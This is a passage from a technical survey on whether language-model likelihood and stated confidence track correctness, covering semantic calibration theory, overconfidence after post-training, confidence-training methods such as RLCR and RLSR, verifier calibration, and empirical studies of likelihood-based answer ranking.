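Yoshida and colleagues show that even a perfect model can have empty translations as its most likely outputs, so better training may not remove them. Suppose a scientific paper has $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training examples contains one of ten equally common bad outputs instead. A perfect model gives each good abstract probability $(1-\varepsilon)/2^{100}$ and each bad output $\varepsilon/10$. The bad outputs become the most likely strings once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about $8 \times 10^{-30}$, which is far less than one example in a trillion. For a simple sentence with only 20 good translations, the bad outputs would have to make up more than a third of the data.

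Another kind of error has the opposite effect. If each word in a 100-word story has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled, a typical story has ten mistakes, and only about one in 38,000 has none. Yet the most likely version of any story is the error-free one, because the correct spelling of each word is more probable than a misspelling.

The rule of thumb from these two cases is that likelihood is highest for whatever varies least. A short factual answer has few right forms, so if the model's mistakes are spread over many wrong names or numbers, a high likelihood is good evidence that the answer is right. A long explanation can be worded correctly in so many ways that a stock phrase or a refusal to answer can be more likely than any one of them. Recent measurements, covered in a later section, support the view that the link between likelihood and correctness changes with the task.

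Mistakes that many people share are the hardest case because they concentrate probability on the same wrong answer. If 60% of the texts on a subject repeat a misconception and 40% state the truth, a model that imitates those texts perfectly will give the misconception a probability of 0.6. Grouping strings by meaning doesn't change that figure, and correcting for length doesn't help either. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of questions that people often get wrong, was an early attempt to measure such errors. It calls them imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that have a high likelihood on the distribution of the model's training text. On this reasoning, a larger model that fits this distribution better should produce more of them.

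Cleaner data would not remove all confident errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues from learning theory that the usual training objectives would lead a model to generate errors even if its training text contained none. A model can also be confidently wrong about facts it gets right under other conditions. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that, in one setting, about 20% of a Mistral model's errors of this type had a probability above 0.5, the threshold that best separated its right answers from its errors. *HACK* (2025) found high certainty in 9% to 43% of such errors, depending on the model, prompt and certainty measure. At every threshold the study tried, correct answers were still certain more often than errors were, so certainty remained useful on average. But a user who accepted only answers above the threshold would still have accepted the confident errors, and no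 further processing of the same probability could have distinguished them from equally likely right answers.

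## When a model's probabilities are calibrated

Calibration concerns the probability of a particular event. For a language model, the event could be that the next token is "Paris", that the whole answer is one exact string, or that the answer names Paris in any wording. A model can be well calibrated for one of these events and poorly calibrated for another. Most of the evidence for good calibration concerns tokens and meanings, not whole strings.

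### Confidence in a meaning

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, start with a function $B$ that sorts every possible output into one of a finite number of classes. For a trivia question, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" would share a class. The probability of class $k$ is the total probability of its strings:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B(x,z)=k} p(z \mid x).$$

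The class with the highest probability is the model's prediction, and that probability is its semantic confidence. The researchers can't add up the probabilities of all possible strings, so they estimate the confidence from 50 sampled answers. If 35 of them mean Paris, 10 mean Lyon and 5 mean Marseille, the semantic confidence is 0.7. The model is semantically calibrated on a set of questions if its predictions are right 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.7, and likewise at every other confidence level.

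Standard training doesn't directly optimize for calibration over meanings. A base model, which is trained only to predict text, learns by minimizing the negative log-likelihood of existing text, one token at a time. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why this calibration might arise anyway, partly with a theorem and partly with conjecture.

### The theorem and the conjecture

Take all the questions on which a model has semantic confidence $c$, and suppose it is right on a share $a$ of them. Now adjust the model by multiplying the probability of every string in its largest class by $e^t$ and rescaling so that everything still sums to one. The average loss on the reference answers changes by

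$$\log\bigl(1-c+c\,e^{t}\bigr) - a\,t.$$

The logarithm comes from the rescaling, and the $a\,t$ term comes from the reference answers that fall in the largest class. At $t=0$ this expression has slope $c-a$, so a slightly negative $t$ lowers the loss if confidence exceeds accuracy, and a slightly positive $t$ lowers it if confidence is below accuracy. Leaving the model unchanged is best only when $c=a$. With a confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.6, the best choice is $t=-0.44$, which brings confidence down to 0.6 and lowers the loss by about 0.023 per question.

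In the theorem, $t$ can be any function of the confidence with values between −1 and 1. A model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no such adjustment lowers its expected loss. This holds for every model, every way of sorting outputs into classes and every distribution of questions. In a more general version, a model is close to calibrated exactly when these adjustments can lower its expected loss only slightly.

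To conclude from the theorem that a real model is calibrated, Nakkiran and colleagues must also assume that pretraining has already made every improvement of this kind that the model could easily learn. This is plausible, since developers watch the loss closely and try hard to lower it, but so far only weaker statements have been proved.

The argument also requires the adjustment to be easy to learn. This is less obvious, because a language model can only change its next-token probabilities. To make a Paris answer less likely, it has to start with the first token, before it is clear what the answer will be. Let $g$ be the probability that an answer beginning with a given run of tokens will end up in the largest class. The adjusted model multiplies the probability of the run's last token by $1-g+g\,e^{t}$ and rescales. The paper proves that a small circuit can do this if it has access to the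 values of $g$, but not that training would find such a circuit.

These steps lead to the testable prediction that a base model should be semantically calibrated on questions where it could easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. Researchers can check this condition without labelled answers, because the model only needs to predict what it would answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

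### Tests on base and post-trained models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Five examples in each prompt showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after writing out its reasoning (for mathematics only). A language model grouped the full-sentence answers by meaning. The researchers measured calibration with a smoothed form of ECE.

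Nearly all the base models, including models with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. A weak model can be wrong most of the time and still be calibrated if its samples disagree often enough.

Many post-trained models, which developers have tuned further to follow instructions, were overconfident. In one comparison of three models descended from Mistral 7B, the base model and a version trained to imitate example responses were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor responses that people or other models prefer. Unlike imitation, preference training doesn't minimize the loss in the theorem.

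Training a model to maximize a reward encourages overconfidence. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, with chances of 60% and 40% of being right. A calibrated model gives them in those proportions and is right 52% of the time. It would be right 60% of the time if it always gave the more likely answer, so a reward for correctness pushes the model's probability for that answer towards 100%.

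Other explanations concern the rewards themselves and the conversation format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that the reward models used in training often favor responses that express high confidence, correct or not. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that instruction-tuned models are much more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

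Written-out reasoning also broke calibration in mathematics, even in base models, but there it led to underconfidence rather than overconfidence. The most common final answer to a GSM8K problem was almost always right, yet it often made up only a modest share of the samples. If only 60% of the samples agree on an answer that is almost certain to be right, the model is underconfident. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

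This fits the conjecture, because a model that needs several steps to solve a problem can't readily predict its final answer before it starts. To test this directly, the researchers trained small add-ons to five Qwen base models to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the distribution of answers the model would give. Calibration error was low where the add-on predicted well and high where it predicted poorly, which happened with the reasoning format and with the smallest model's sentence answers. These results support the conjecture, but the comparison had only 15 data points, all from one model family and one dataset.

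The theory is also limited to questions that resemble the training text. This matters for catching confident errors, because Nakkiran and colleagues expect the theory may fail on the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

### What semantic calibration leaves open

None of this shows that the likelihood of a single string is calibrated. The adjustment in the theorem multiplies every string in a class by the same factor, so it doesn't change how the model divides the class's probability among phrasings. Suppose a model is calibrated over meanings and has a semantic confidence of 0.7, but its most likely sentence has a likelihood of 0.05. That sentence is right about 70% of the time, so 0.05 is far too low as an estimate of its chance of being right.

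One could apply the theorem to strings by treating each string as its own class. But calibration would then mean that the model's top string matches the reference text word for word as often as its likelihood indicates, which is not the same as the answer being correct. This difference matters for full-sentence answers, where base models were calibrated over meanings, but the greedy likelihood that Aichberger and colleagues tested was not much better than guessing.

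Semantic calibration is also little help in choosing between answers to one question. It covers only the largest class, which is the most common meaning, so the probabilities of the second and third most common meanings can be badly wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues considered requiring calibration for all classes at once and concluded that this is too much to expect in general.

### Measurements on token probabilities

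Language models were poorly calibrated in early tests, before chatbots were common. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2021) tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on multiple-choice questions and on questions whose answers are spans of a given passage. They calculated the confidence in each candidate answer by dividing its sequence likelihood by the total for all the candidates. Their main model, a T5 with 3 billion parameters fine-tuned on question answering, had an accuracy of 77% and an ECE of 0.095 on one group of multiple-choice tests. On a harder set, its accuracy was 44% and its ECE was 0.222. Most confidences were close to 0 or 1. BART and GPT-2, fine-tuned in the same way, had ECEs of 0.166 and 0.243 on the easier tests.

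Wording caused part of the miscalibration. For one question, the model assigned a probability of 0.04 to the right answer, "devoted", and 0.94 to its synonym "dedicated". Adding up the probabilities of several paraphrases improved calibration a little. Fine-tuning the model to separate right from wrong candidates reduced ECE on the easier tests from 0.095 to 0.057, and temperature scaling then reduced it to 0.049. The temperature fitted on the training datasets was 1.35, but the best value for the test datasets was 1.13, so the correction left the model underconfident where it had been overconfident.

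These results don't contradict those of Nakkiran and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues scored fixed candidates by string and computed ECE over every candidate, including those the model rejected. Their main model had also been tuned on particular question-answering datasets and tested on others.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) report a much larger set of measurements in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. They first asked base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and used the letter's probability, normalized over the options, as the confidence. With such a short answer, token probability and sequence likelihood are nearly the same. Calibration was worse on reasoning problems than on factual recall, and instruction tuning made it worse in most model families, though not in Mistral's. Many tuned models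 put almost all their probability on one letter for nearly every question, a pattern Müller and colleagues call polarization.

Reasoning models differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early, and their final probabilities were polarized. The DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models compared several options in their written reasoning. Their probabilities were more spread out, and they were calibrated about as well as base models or better. Training methods probably explain the difference, but the developers haven't published enough detail to test this. The timing of the measurement may matter too. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that, after reinforcement learning, confidence became informative only once the model had committed to a line of reasoning. After distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's feedback on its own outputs, confidence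 was useful early on and could later become inversely related to accuracy.

Müller and colleagues then scored 685,000 long responses from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models in four ways. The confidence levels that the models stated in words clustered at a few high values, and P(True) was polarized like the letter probabilities. The third method multiplied together the confidence values of all the tokens, so its scores fell to nearly zero on long responses whether or not they were right, as plain sequence likelihood would. Only the fourth method, agreement among ten sampled answers, was well calibrated.

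That last result is hard to reconcile with the finding that reasoning breaks semantic calibration. Müller and colleagues present theirs as an extension from short answers to reasoning, but Nakkiran and colleagues had already tested reasoning and found miscalibration. Differences in method could explain some of the gap. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the models judge each option separately as correct or incorrect, which changes the event that the confidence refers to. Their summary comparison of the four methods uses the correlation between confidence and accuracy across confidence levels, which can be high even when a score is consistently too low. Agreement does track accuracy in long reasoning, but 60% agreement may not mean a 60% chance of being right.

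Müller and colleagues also argue that recalibration can't help a polarized score because the score no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. This is true if the scores are tied, but values between 0.99 and 1 can still rank right answers above wrong ones. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), for example, the average probability of a model's answer tokens had an ECE of 0.36 but an AUROC of 0.72 after reinforcement learning on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. On mathematics, its AUROC was only 0.52, so this ranking isn't always preserved.

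### Training the generator to be a better judge

If standard training doesn't make a generator's confidence reliable, one can add reliability as a training goal. Some methods change the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, while others train it to state its confidence as a number.

Sequence likelihood calibration, or SLiC, changes the likelihood. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, developed it for tasks such as summarization. They generate several candidates for each training prompt and measure how similar each one is to the reference text, using the model's own internal representations. Training then continues with a loss on pairs of candidates. For a candidate $y^{+}$ that is closer to the reference than $y^{-}$, one version is

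$$\max\bigl(0,\ \beta - \log p(y^{+} \mid x) + \log p(y^{-} \mid x)\bigr),$$

with a second term that keeps the model close to its starting point. If $\beta$ is 1 and the better candidate has a log-likelihood of −12 against −10 for the worse one, the loss is 3. It reaches zero once the better candidate leads by 1.

The method largely removed the beam search problems described earlier. In tests with up to 20 candidates, summaries kept improving as the number of candidates grew, and length normalization made almost no difference. However, the method's name is misleading in the context of confidence. Zhao and colleagues note that calibration in classification usually means matching probabilities to accuracy, whereas their method aligns likelihood with similarity to a reference. The loss compares candidates for the same prompt, so it improves how they are ranked but doesn't tie the level of the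 likelihood to the chance of being right.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) also changes the distribution of answers. The reward combines each sampled response's correctness and its agreement in meaning with the other samples. The model does not output a confidence estimate, so users would infer one from how often new samples agree.

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR, trains a stated confidence. The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and writes a number $q$ between 0 and 1. Damani and colleagues reward it with

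$$R = \mathbb{1}\{\text{correct}\} - \bigl(q-\mathbb{1}\{\text{correct}\}\bigr)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest at $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, the model can do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer. An answer with an even chance of being right then has an expected reward of at most $0.5-0.69=-0.19$, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, gets 0.

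Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA and tested it on that dataset and six others. The first three scores below rate answers from a model rewarded only for correctness. The trained classifier is a separate model that learned from labels on such answers. The model trained with RLCR produces its own answers, which are nearly as accurate on HotpotQA (62.1% against 63.0%).

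| Confidence score | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets AUROC | Other datasets ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, correctness reward only | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Average answer-token probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Trained classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Stated, RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the trained classifier was far better calibrated than the token probabilities but worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. In a parallel experiment on mathematics, the classifier did better on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.52 for the token probabilities. RLCR matched the classifier's ECE of 0.10 on mathematics, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.67, unless the researchers first fine-tuned the model on examples of uncertainty analysis.

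The confidences a model states after RLCR training can be calibrated without being very informative. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that stated confidences still clustered at a few high values after this kind of training. Fine-tuning the model on better-spread confidences before the reinforcement learning reduced this clustering and lowered ECE.

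Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, argue that a system meant to withhold doubtful answers should be trained on ranking directly. Their method, RLSR, also works on a stated confidence. It pools 1,536 responses to many different prompts and sorts them from least to most confident. The response at rank $r$ out of $N$ gets the weight

$$\alpha_r = \sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{1}{N-j+1},$$

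and its reward is $+\alpha_r$ if it is right and $-\alpha_r$ if it is wrong. With four responses, the weights are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, so an error at the top costs about eight times as much as one at the bottom. The weights come from the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the average risk over all levels of coverage.

On HotpotQA, RLSR had an AURC of 0.44 and RLCR had 0.51 (lower is better). RLSR's ECE was much worse, at 0.24 against 0.05, which isn't surprising because its reward depends only on the order of the confidences. On questions where the models trained with the different rewards were all right or all wrong, RLCR's mean confidence was 0.45 for right answers and 0.39 for wrong ones, while RLSR's was 0.89 and 0.52. RLSR's confidences are too high on average, but they separate right answers from wrong ones much better. A monotonic correction could bring RLSR's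 confidences down to the right level afterwards, but it couldn't improve the order of RLCR's.

### Calibration of trained scorers

A verifier trained to label answers right or wrong has an advantage over a generator, because its training loss depends on whether the answer is correct. If that loss is proper, as binary cross-entropy is, the reasoning about semantic confidence also applies to the verifier's output. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for a strictly proper loss (one whose expected value is minimized only by the true probability), a predictor is perfectly calibrated on a distribution if and only if no function applied to its output would lower its expected loss there.

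If a verifier gives a score of 0.8 to a group of answers and 60% of them are right, its average cross-entropy on that group is 0.78. Changing the score to 0.6 reduces this to 0.67. A large network can usually learn this correction in its last layers, so training that continues until no easy gains remain should remove the error.

Minimizing log loss doesn't calibrate every kind of scorer. Błasiok and colleagues give an example in which a single feature is spread evenly from −3 to 1 for wrong cases and from −1 to 3 for right ones. Between −1 and 1, the true probability of being right is always 0.5, but logistic regression has to fit a rising curve, and even the best fit is badly miscalibrated. Linear probes on a model's hidden states are logistic regressions, so they can have the same problem.

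Calibration on new answers also requires a low loss on new answers. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that large language models tend to be calibrated partly because their training sets are so big that training loss and test loss are nearly equal, while older image classifiers memorized small datasets and became overconfident. Verifiers often learn from a few thousand problems, so they are at more risk of overfitting in the same way. Calibration varies between scorers even on familiar data. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) tests scorers of translations into formal logic and reports an ECE of 0.069 for a generative verifier, and 0.119 and 0.132 for two reward models with separate scoring layers.

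The guarantee applies to one distribution of questions and answers, and changing the generator changes that distribution. Suppose half the answers in training were right, and a score of 0.8 was calibrated. A right answer was then four times as likely as a wrong one to score 0.8. If a weaker generator is right only 20% of the time, and its right and wrong answers otherwise look the same as before, the chance that an answer scored 0.8 is right falls to 50%. In this simple case, a higher score still means a higher chance of being right, so a user would only need a new threshold. Real changes can also introduce new kinds of mistakes, and then a higher score may no longer mean a higher chance of being right.

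Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found this kind of overconfidence in process reward models, which score a solution step by step. The scores often overstated the chance that a partial solution would lead to a right answer, most of all for weaker generators and for competition problems unlike the training data. Some of this error is unavoidable because the chance of success depends on which model will finish the solution, and the scorer doesn't have that information. Temperature scaling wasn't enough to correct the scores.

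Calibration error need not matter when picking the best of several candidates, because only the order of their scores counts. It matters when the score determines how much computation to use. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, reaching a 95% chance of at least one success takes about $\log 0.05/\log(1-p)$ attempts. For a score of 0.5, that is five attempts. If the true probability is 0.1, five attempts give only a 41% chance of at least one success, and reaching 95% takes 29 attempts.

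Training a reward model on pairwise preferences doesn't push it towards calibration even initially, because a pairwise loss doesn't fix the level of the scores. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that a reward used in training should stay calibrated as the generator changes. A proper loss on a fixed set of labels can't ensure that. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the classifier trained on HotpotQA answers had an ECE of 0.07 on that dataset and 0.24 on the others. The corresponding figures for the classifier trained on mathematics were 0.10 and 0.33.

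## How well likelihood ranks answers in practice

An answer's likelihood can be far lower than its probability of being right and still rank right answers above wrong ones, which is enough for choosing an answer or setting a cut-off. *When are likely answers right?*, by Johannes Zenn and Jonas Geiping, measures how often likelihood ranks answers correctly for base and post-trained Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. The six benchmarks cover competition mathematics (MATH500), graduate-level science (GPQA), three subjects from a general knowledge test (MMLU), medical exams (MedQA), programming (HumanEval) and following formatting instructions (IFEval).

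The study uses eight decoding methods. Four adjust the probabilities of individual tokens, for example by sampling at a low temperature, which makes probable tokens even more probable. Beam search and best-of-N look for the most likely whole answer. Best-of-N does this by drawing N answers and keeping the most likely one. Two forms of power sampling draw whole answers with probability proportional to $p(y \mid x)^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 4$, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

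### Likelihood and correctness at four levels

With the model, benchmark and decoding method held fixed, answers with a higher likelihood were usually correct more often. This correlation across questions was strongest on MATH500, for both base and post-trained models. It was positive for post-trained models on nearly every benchmark. Base models varied more, and their correlation on IFEval was consistently negative. Zenn and Geiping suggest that base models may have seen too few examples of instruction following. A model trained on ordinary prose may give its highest probability to an ordinary-looking continuation, even if it doesn't follow the format requested in the prompt. The decoding method made little difference to these correlations, except for beam search, whose implementation adjusts for length.

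The link did not hold across a method's settings. Changing them, for instance by drawing more samples in best-of-N, could nearly always make the answers likelier, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. The link did not hold across methods either. Many gave likelier and more accurate answers than low-temperature sampling, especially on MATH500, but on other benchmarks many gave likelier and less accurate ones. No method reliably beat low-temperature sampling on all the benchmarks, even with its best setting chosen in hindsight.

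The researchers sampled 32 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.25 and computed the rank correlation between likelihood and correctness within each set. The correlations were spread evenly around zero, and only MATH500 had a positive average. Some of this spread is chance, because correlations over 32 answers would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.18 even if likelihood were unrelated to correctness. A strongly negative correlation for one prompt therefore doesn't show that likelihood tends to be higher for wrong answers to that prompt. The low temperature may also have weakened the correlations by excluding most of the unlikely answers.

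Question difficulty could explain why likelihood ranks answers better across questions than within one. Answers to easy questions tend to have higher likelihood and to be correct more often than answers to hard ones. This difference disappears when all the answers are to the same question. The result agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that certainty measures distinguish between questions better than between answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues found slightly better ranking within questions, with length-normalized likelihood ordering 59% of pairs correctly.

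Correlations within a prompt tended to be higher when more of the 32 answers were right, although the variation was large. This would be expected if likelihood mainly measures how typical an answer is, because right answers would then have higher likelihoods than wrong ones only when most answers are right.

This matters for voting, where a system samples several solutions and returns the most common final answer. For low-temperature samples from Qwen3 models, giving every solution one vote mostly beat weighting votes by likelihood. Besides the weak correlations, scale can be a problem if the weights are plain sequence likelihoods. If the average token log-probabilities of two 300-token solutions differ by only 0.01, their likelihoods differ by a factor of 20, so one vote can outweigh many others. Taubenfeld and colleagues avoided this by fitting a temperature to the weights.

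Zenn and Geiping also fine-tuned Qwen3 base models on the models' own high-likelihood answers, without checking whether they were correct. This often helped on MATH500, where likelihood and correctness agree best, and gave mixed results on the other benchmarks.

### Correlations from groups and from single answers

Some of the correlations across questions look very strong, and the one for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on MATH500 is close to perfect. This is partly because the study calculates them from group averages, which hide the mixture of right and wrong answers inside each group. It sorts the answers by log-likelihood into ten groups of equal size and takes the mean log-likelihood and the accuracy of each group. It then computes a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, over the ten pairs of averages.

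Suppose that mean log-likelihood rises in equal steps from group to group, and that accuracy rises in equal steps from 35% to 65%. The ten points lie on a straight line, so the grouped correlation is 1. If each answer takes its group's mean log-likelihood as its score, the correlation over single answers is

$$r_{\text{single}} = r_{\text{grouped}} \times \frac{\text{SD of the group accuracies}}{\sqrt{a(1-a)}},$$

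where SD is the standard deviation and $a$ is the overall accuracy. In this example it is 0.096 / 0.5, or 0.19. The AUROC is 0.61, and someone who trusted only the top group would still be wrong 35% of the time.

Zenn and Geiping also report Spearman correlations, which compare the order of individual answers. These show the same pattern across benchmarks and models but are less extreme. The direction of the link therefore doesn't depend on the grouping, but the grouped figures overstate how informative likelihood is about any one answer.

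Over all combinations of model, benchmark and method, the across-question correlation tended to be higher where the model was more accurate (r = 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones). Likelihood is thus least useful on the tasks where errors are most common. However, the points cluster by benchmark, so the trend largely reflects differences between six benchmarks. Noise may also contribute, because correlations based on very few right answers tend to be weak. With 500 answers and an accuracy of 4%, each group of 50 contains two right answers on average.

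### Good ranking with poor calibration

Zenn and Geiping were surprised that post-trained models had the more consistently positive correlations, since researchers usually consider base models better calibrated. The two observations are compatible because calibration depends on how closely the likelihood matches the share of right answers, which a correlation does not measure. Suppose a base model has confidences of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on three equally large groups of questions, with accuracies to match. If post-training changes the confidences to 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 but leaves the accuracies alone, ECE rises from 0 to 0.45. The AUROC does not change, because the groups stay in the same order.

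In practice, a score can rank answers well but be poorly calibrated. *The Origins of Stochasticity*, a 2026 benchmark of uncertainty methods, reports that in one case semantic entropy on a small Llama model had an AUROC of 0.77 and an ECE of 0.45. Post-training can also damage the ranking if it pushes nearly all scores to the same value. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tested a post-trained Qwen reasoning model on short factual questions. Its stated confidences and P(True) scores were nearly all close to certainty, and their AUROCs were only 0.56 and 0.60. Agreement among 16 sampled answers varied much more between questions and had an AUROC of 0.83.

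### A test with criteria fixed in advance

In *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*, Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026) at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information asked whether an organization could rely on length-normalized likelihood after fine-tuning a model on its own documents. They set their criteria for success before the runs, which left less room for picking favorable results afterwards. They tested Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions drawn from passages in technical documents and encyclopedia articles. The models had to answer without seeing the passages.

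Likelihood's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 across combinations of model and document collection, and its ECE ranged from 0.48 to 0.72. The base models had similarly large ECEs without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning did not cause the miscalibration. Three other scores computed from the same token probabilities did about as well as likelihood: the lowest token probability, the average entropy, and the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens.

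In the Llama deployment, with 2,860 questions, the mean confidence was 0.65 but only 7.3% of the answers were right. Accuracy rose from 1.0% in the least confident tenth of the answers to 24.1% in the most confident tenth. The score was informative, since the most confident tenth held about a third of all the right answers, but it was a poor basis for trusting an answer. Even a perfect ranking would have reached only 73% accuracy in the top tenth, because so few answers were right.

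Another problem with the 24.1% figure is that about half of the data behind it came from a faulty prompt template, which made the model keep generating text until it reached the length limit. After the team corrected the template and regenerated that half, its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.60 and its ECE from 0.69 to 0.49.

Recalibrating the finished score necessarily left the ranking unchanged. Changing the temperature of the token probabilities reordered the answers but rarely helped. AUROC improved in none of the 13 cases at a temperature of 0.5, in five at a temperature of 2, and in four at a temperature of 5.

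Both practical uses of the score failed the criteria. In one, the score helped select questions for further training. Leaving it out of the selection rule made no detectable difference on Llama and Qwen, and on Gemma the rule passed both of its main criteria only without the score. In the other, the score helped decide whether to use the model's own answer or one based on retrieved passages. The model was right where retrieval was wrong on only 5 to 14 of the 2,860 questions, so even a perfect score would have barely improved the results, and the test is weak evidence about likelihood.

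The very low closed-book accuracy limits what the study can show about likelihood in general. If the pattern Zenn and Geiping found holds here, likelihood should be weakest in such a setting. Lee and colleagues also didn't test a trained scorer, so their results can't show whether one would have ranked the same answers better.

### Repairs that need no training

Researchers have tried to improve likelihood by combining the generator's own token probabilities in different ways. Length normalization is the oldest of these methods, and its effect varies widely. Zenn and Geiping found that it hardly changed the rank correlations across questions. It would not change them if all the answers had the same length.

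Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024), in *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood*, tested normalization on three sets of questions with Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral models. It raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.04 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and by 0.01 to 0.03 on questions about a given story. On TriviaQA, it lowered AUROC by less than 0.01. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, report that normalization lowered AUROC in eight of ten settings on TriviaQA and a set of science questions, once by 0.22. However, they graded answers by word overlap, which can favor plain likelihood for reasons unrelated to correctness.

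Averaging gives every token the same weight, although most tokens in a sentence don't affect whether it answers the question. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about what Neil Armstrong did on July 20, 1969. If the answer repeats the date and mentions Buzz Aldrin, those words add to the length but hardly bear on whether the answer is right. Their score replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

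$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1.$$

The weights come from attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. The researchers show the model its own answer and ask whether it is correct. They ignore the verdict and record how much attention the model gives each token of the answer at that point. A model has many attention heads (1,024 in Mistral 7B), and most serve other purposes, so the researchers test each head on 1,000 questions with labeled answers and average the ten that work best.

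In the earlier example, the answer contained a doubtful name with a probability of 0.2 and 19 other tokens with a probability of 0.99 each. Length normalization gave this answer a score of 0.91. Giving the name half of the total weight would lower the score to 0.44.

The weighted score had a higher AUROC than both plain and normalized likelihood in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The gain over the better of the two was 0.02 to 0.06 on Natural Questions and at most 0.02 on the other datasets. Using heads chosen on the story questions reduced the gain on Natural Questions to about 0.015, roughly the size of the variation between random splits of the data. TokenSAR, an earlier method, removes one token at a time and gives more weight to tokens whose removal changes the meaning. It did only slightly better than normalized likelihood on Natural Questions and no better on TriviaQA.

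Other fixes use the probabilities of several answers to the same question. A model may give its top answer a low probability because many other answers are equally good. To address this, Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, generate 100 answers by beam search and compute two scores. One is the ratio of the top answer's probability to that of the $k$-th answer. The other is the sum of the squares of the 100 probabilities after they are rescaled to sum to one, which is high when a few answers have most of the probability.

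At least one of these scores beat the older methods on six of nine datasets for BART and on four of nine for Flan-T5, both small models by current standards. The results were erratic. On German–English translation with BART, the ratio had a correlation of 0.65 with translation quality, compared with 0.03 for the average token probability. With Flan-T5, the average token probability did better, at 0.37 compared with 0.21. The published correlations are also absolute values, so a score that ranked bad answers above good ones would look as useful as one that ranked them correctly.

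Nguyen and colleagues estimate the entropy of the model's answers from the $K$ most likely ones, with probabilities $p_1 \ge \ldots \ge p_K$. No other answer is more likely than $p_K$, so each of them contributes at least $-\log p_K$ per unit of probability. This gives a lower bound on the entropy, which they use as the uncertainty score:

$$H \ge -\Bigl(1-\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\Bigr)\log p_K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i.$$

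With $K = 1$, the bound is the negative log-likelihood of the top answer, the quantity that G-NLL estimates. The method keeps every answer whose probability exceeds a threshold, so $K$ varies between questions.

The threshold can reverse which of two questions is ranked as more uncertain. Suppose the threshold is 0.05. The first question has two answers with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, plus five answers at 0.02 each. The second has one answer at 0.5 and 25 at 0.02 each. The entropies are 1.1 and 2.3, so the model's answers vary more on the second question. But the bound is 0.80 for the first and 0.69 for the second, so it ranks the second as less uncertain.

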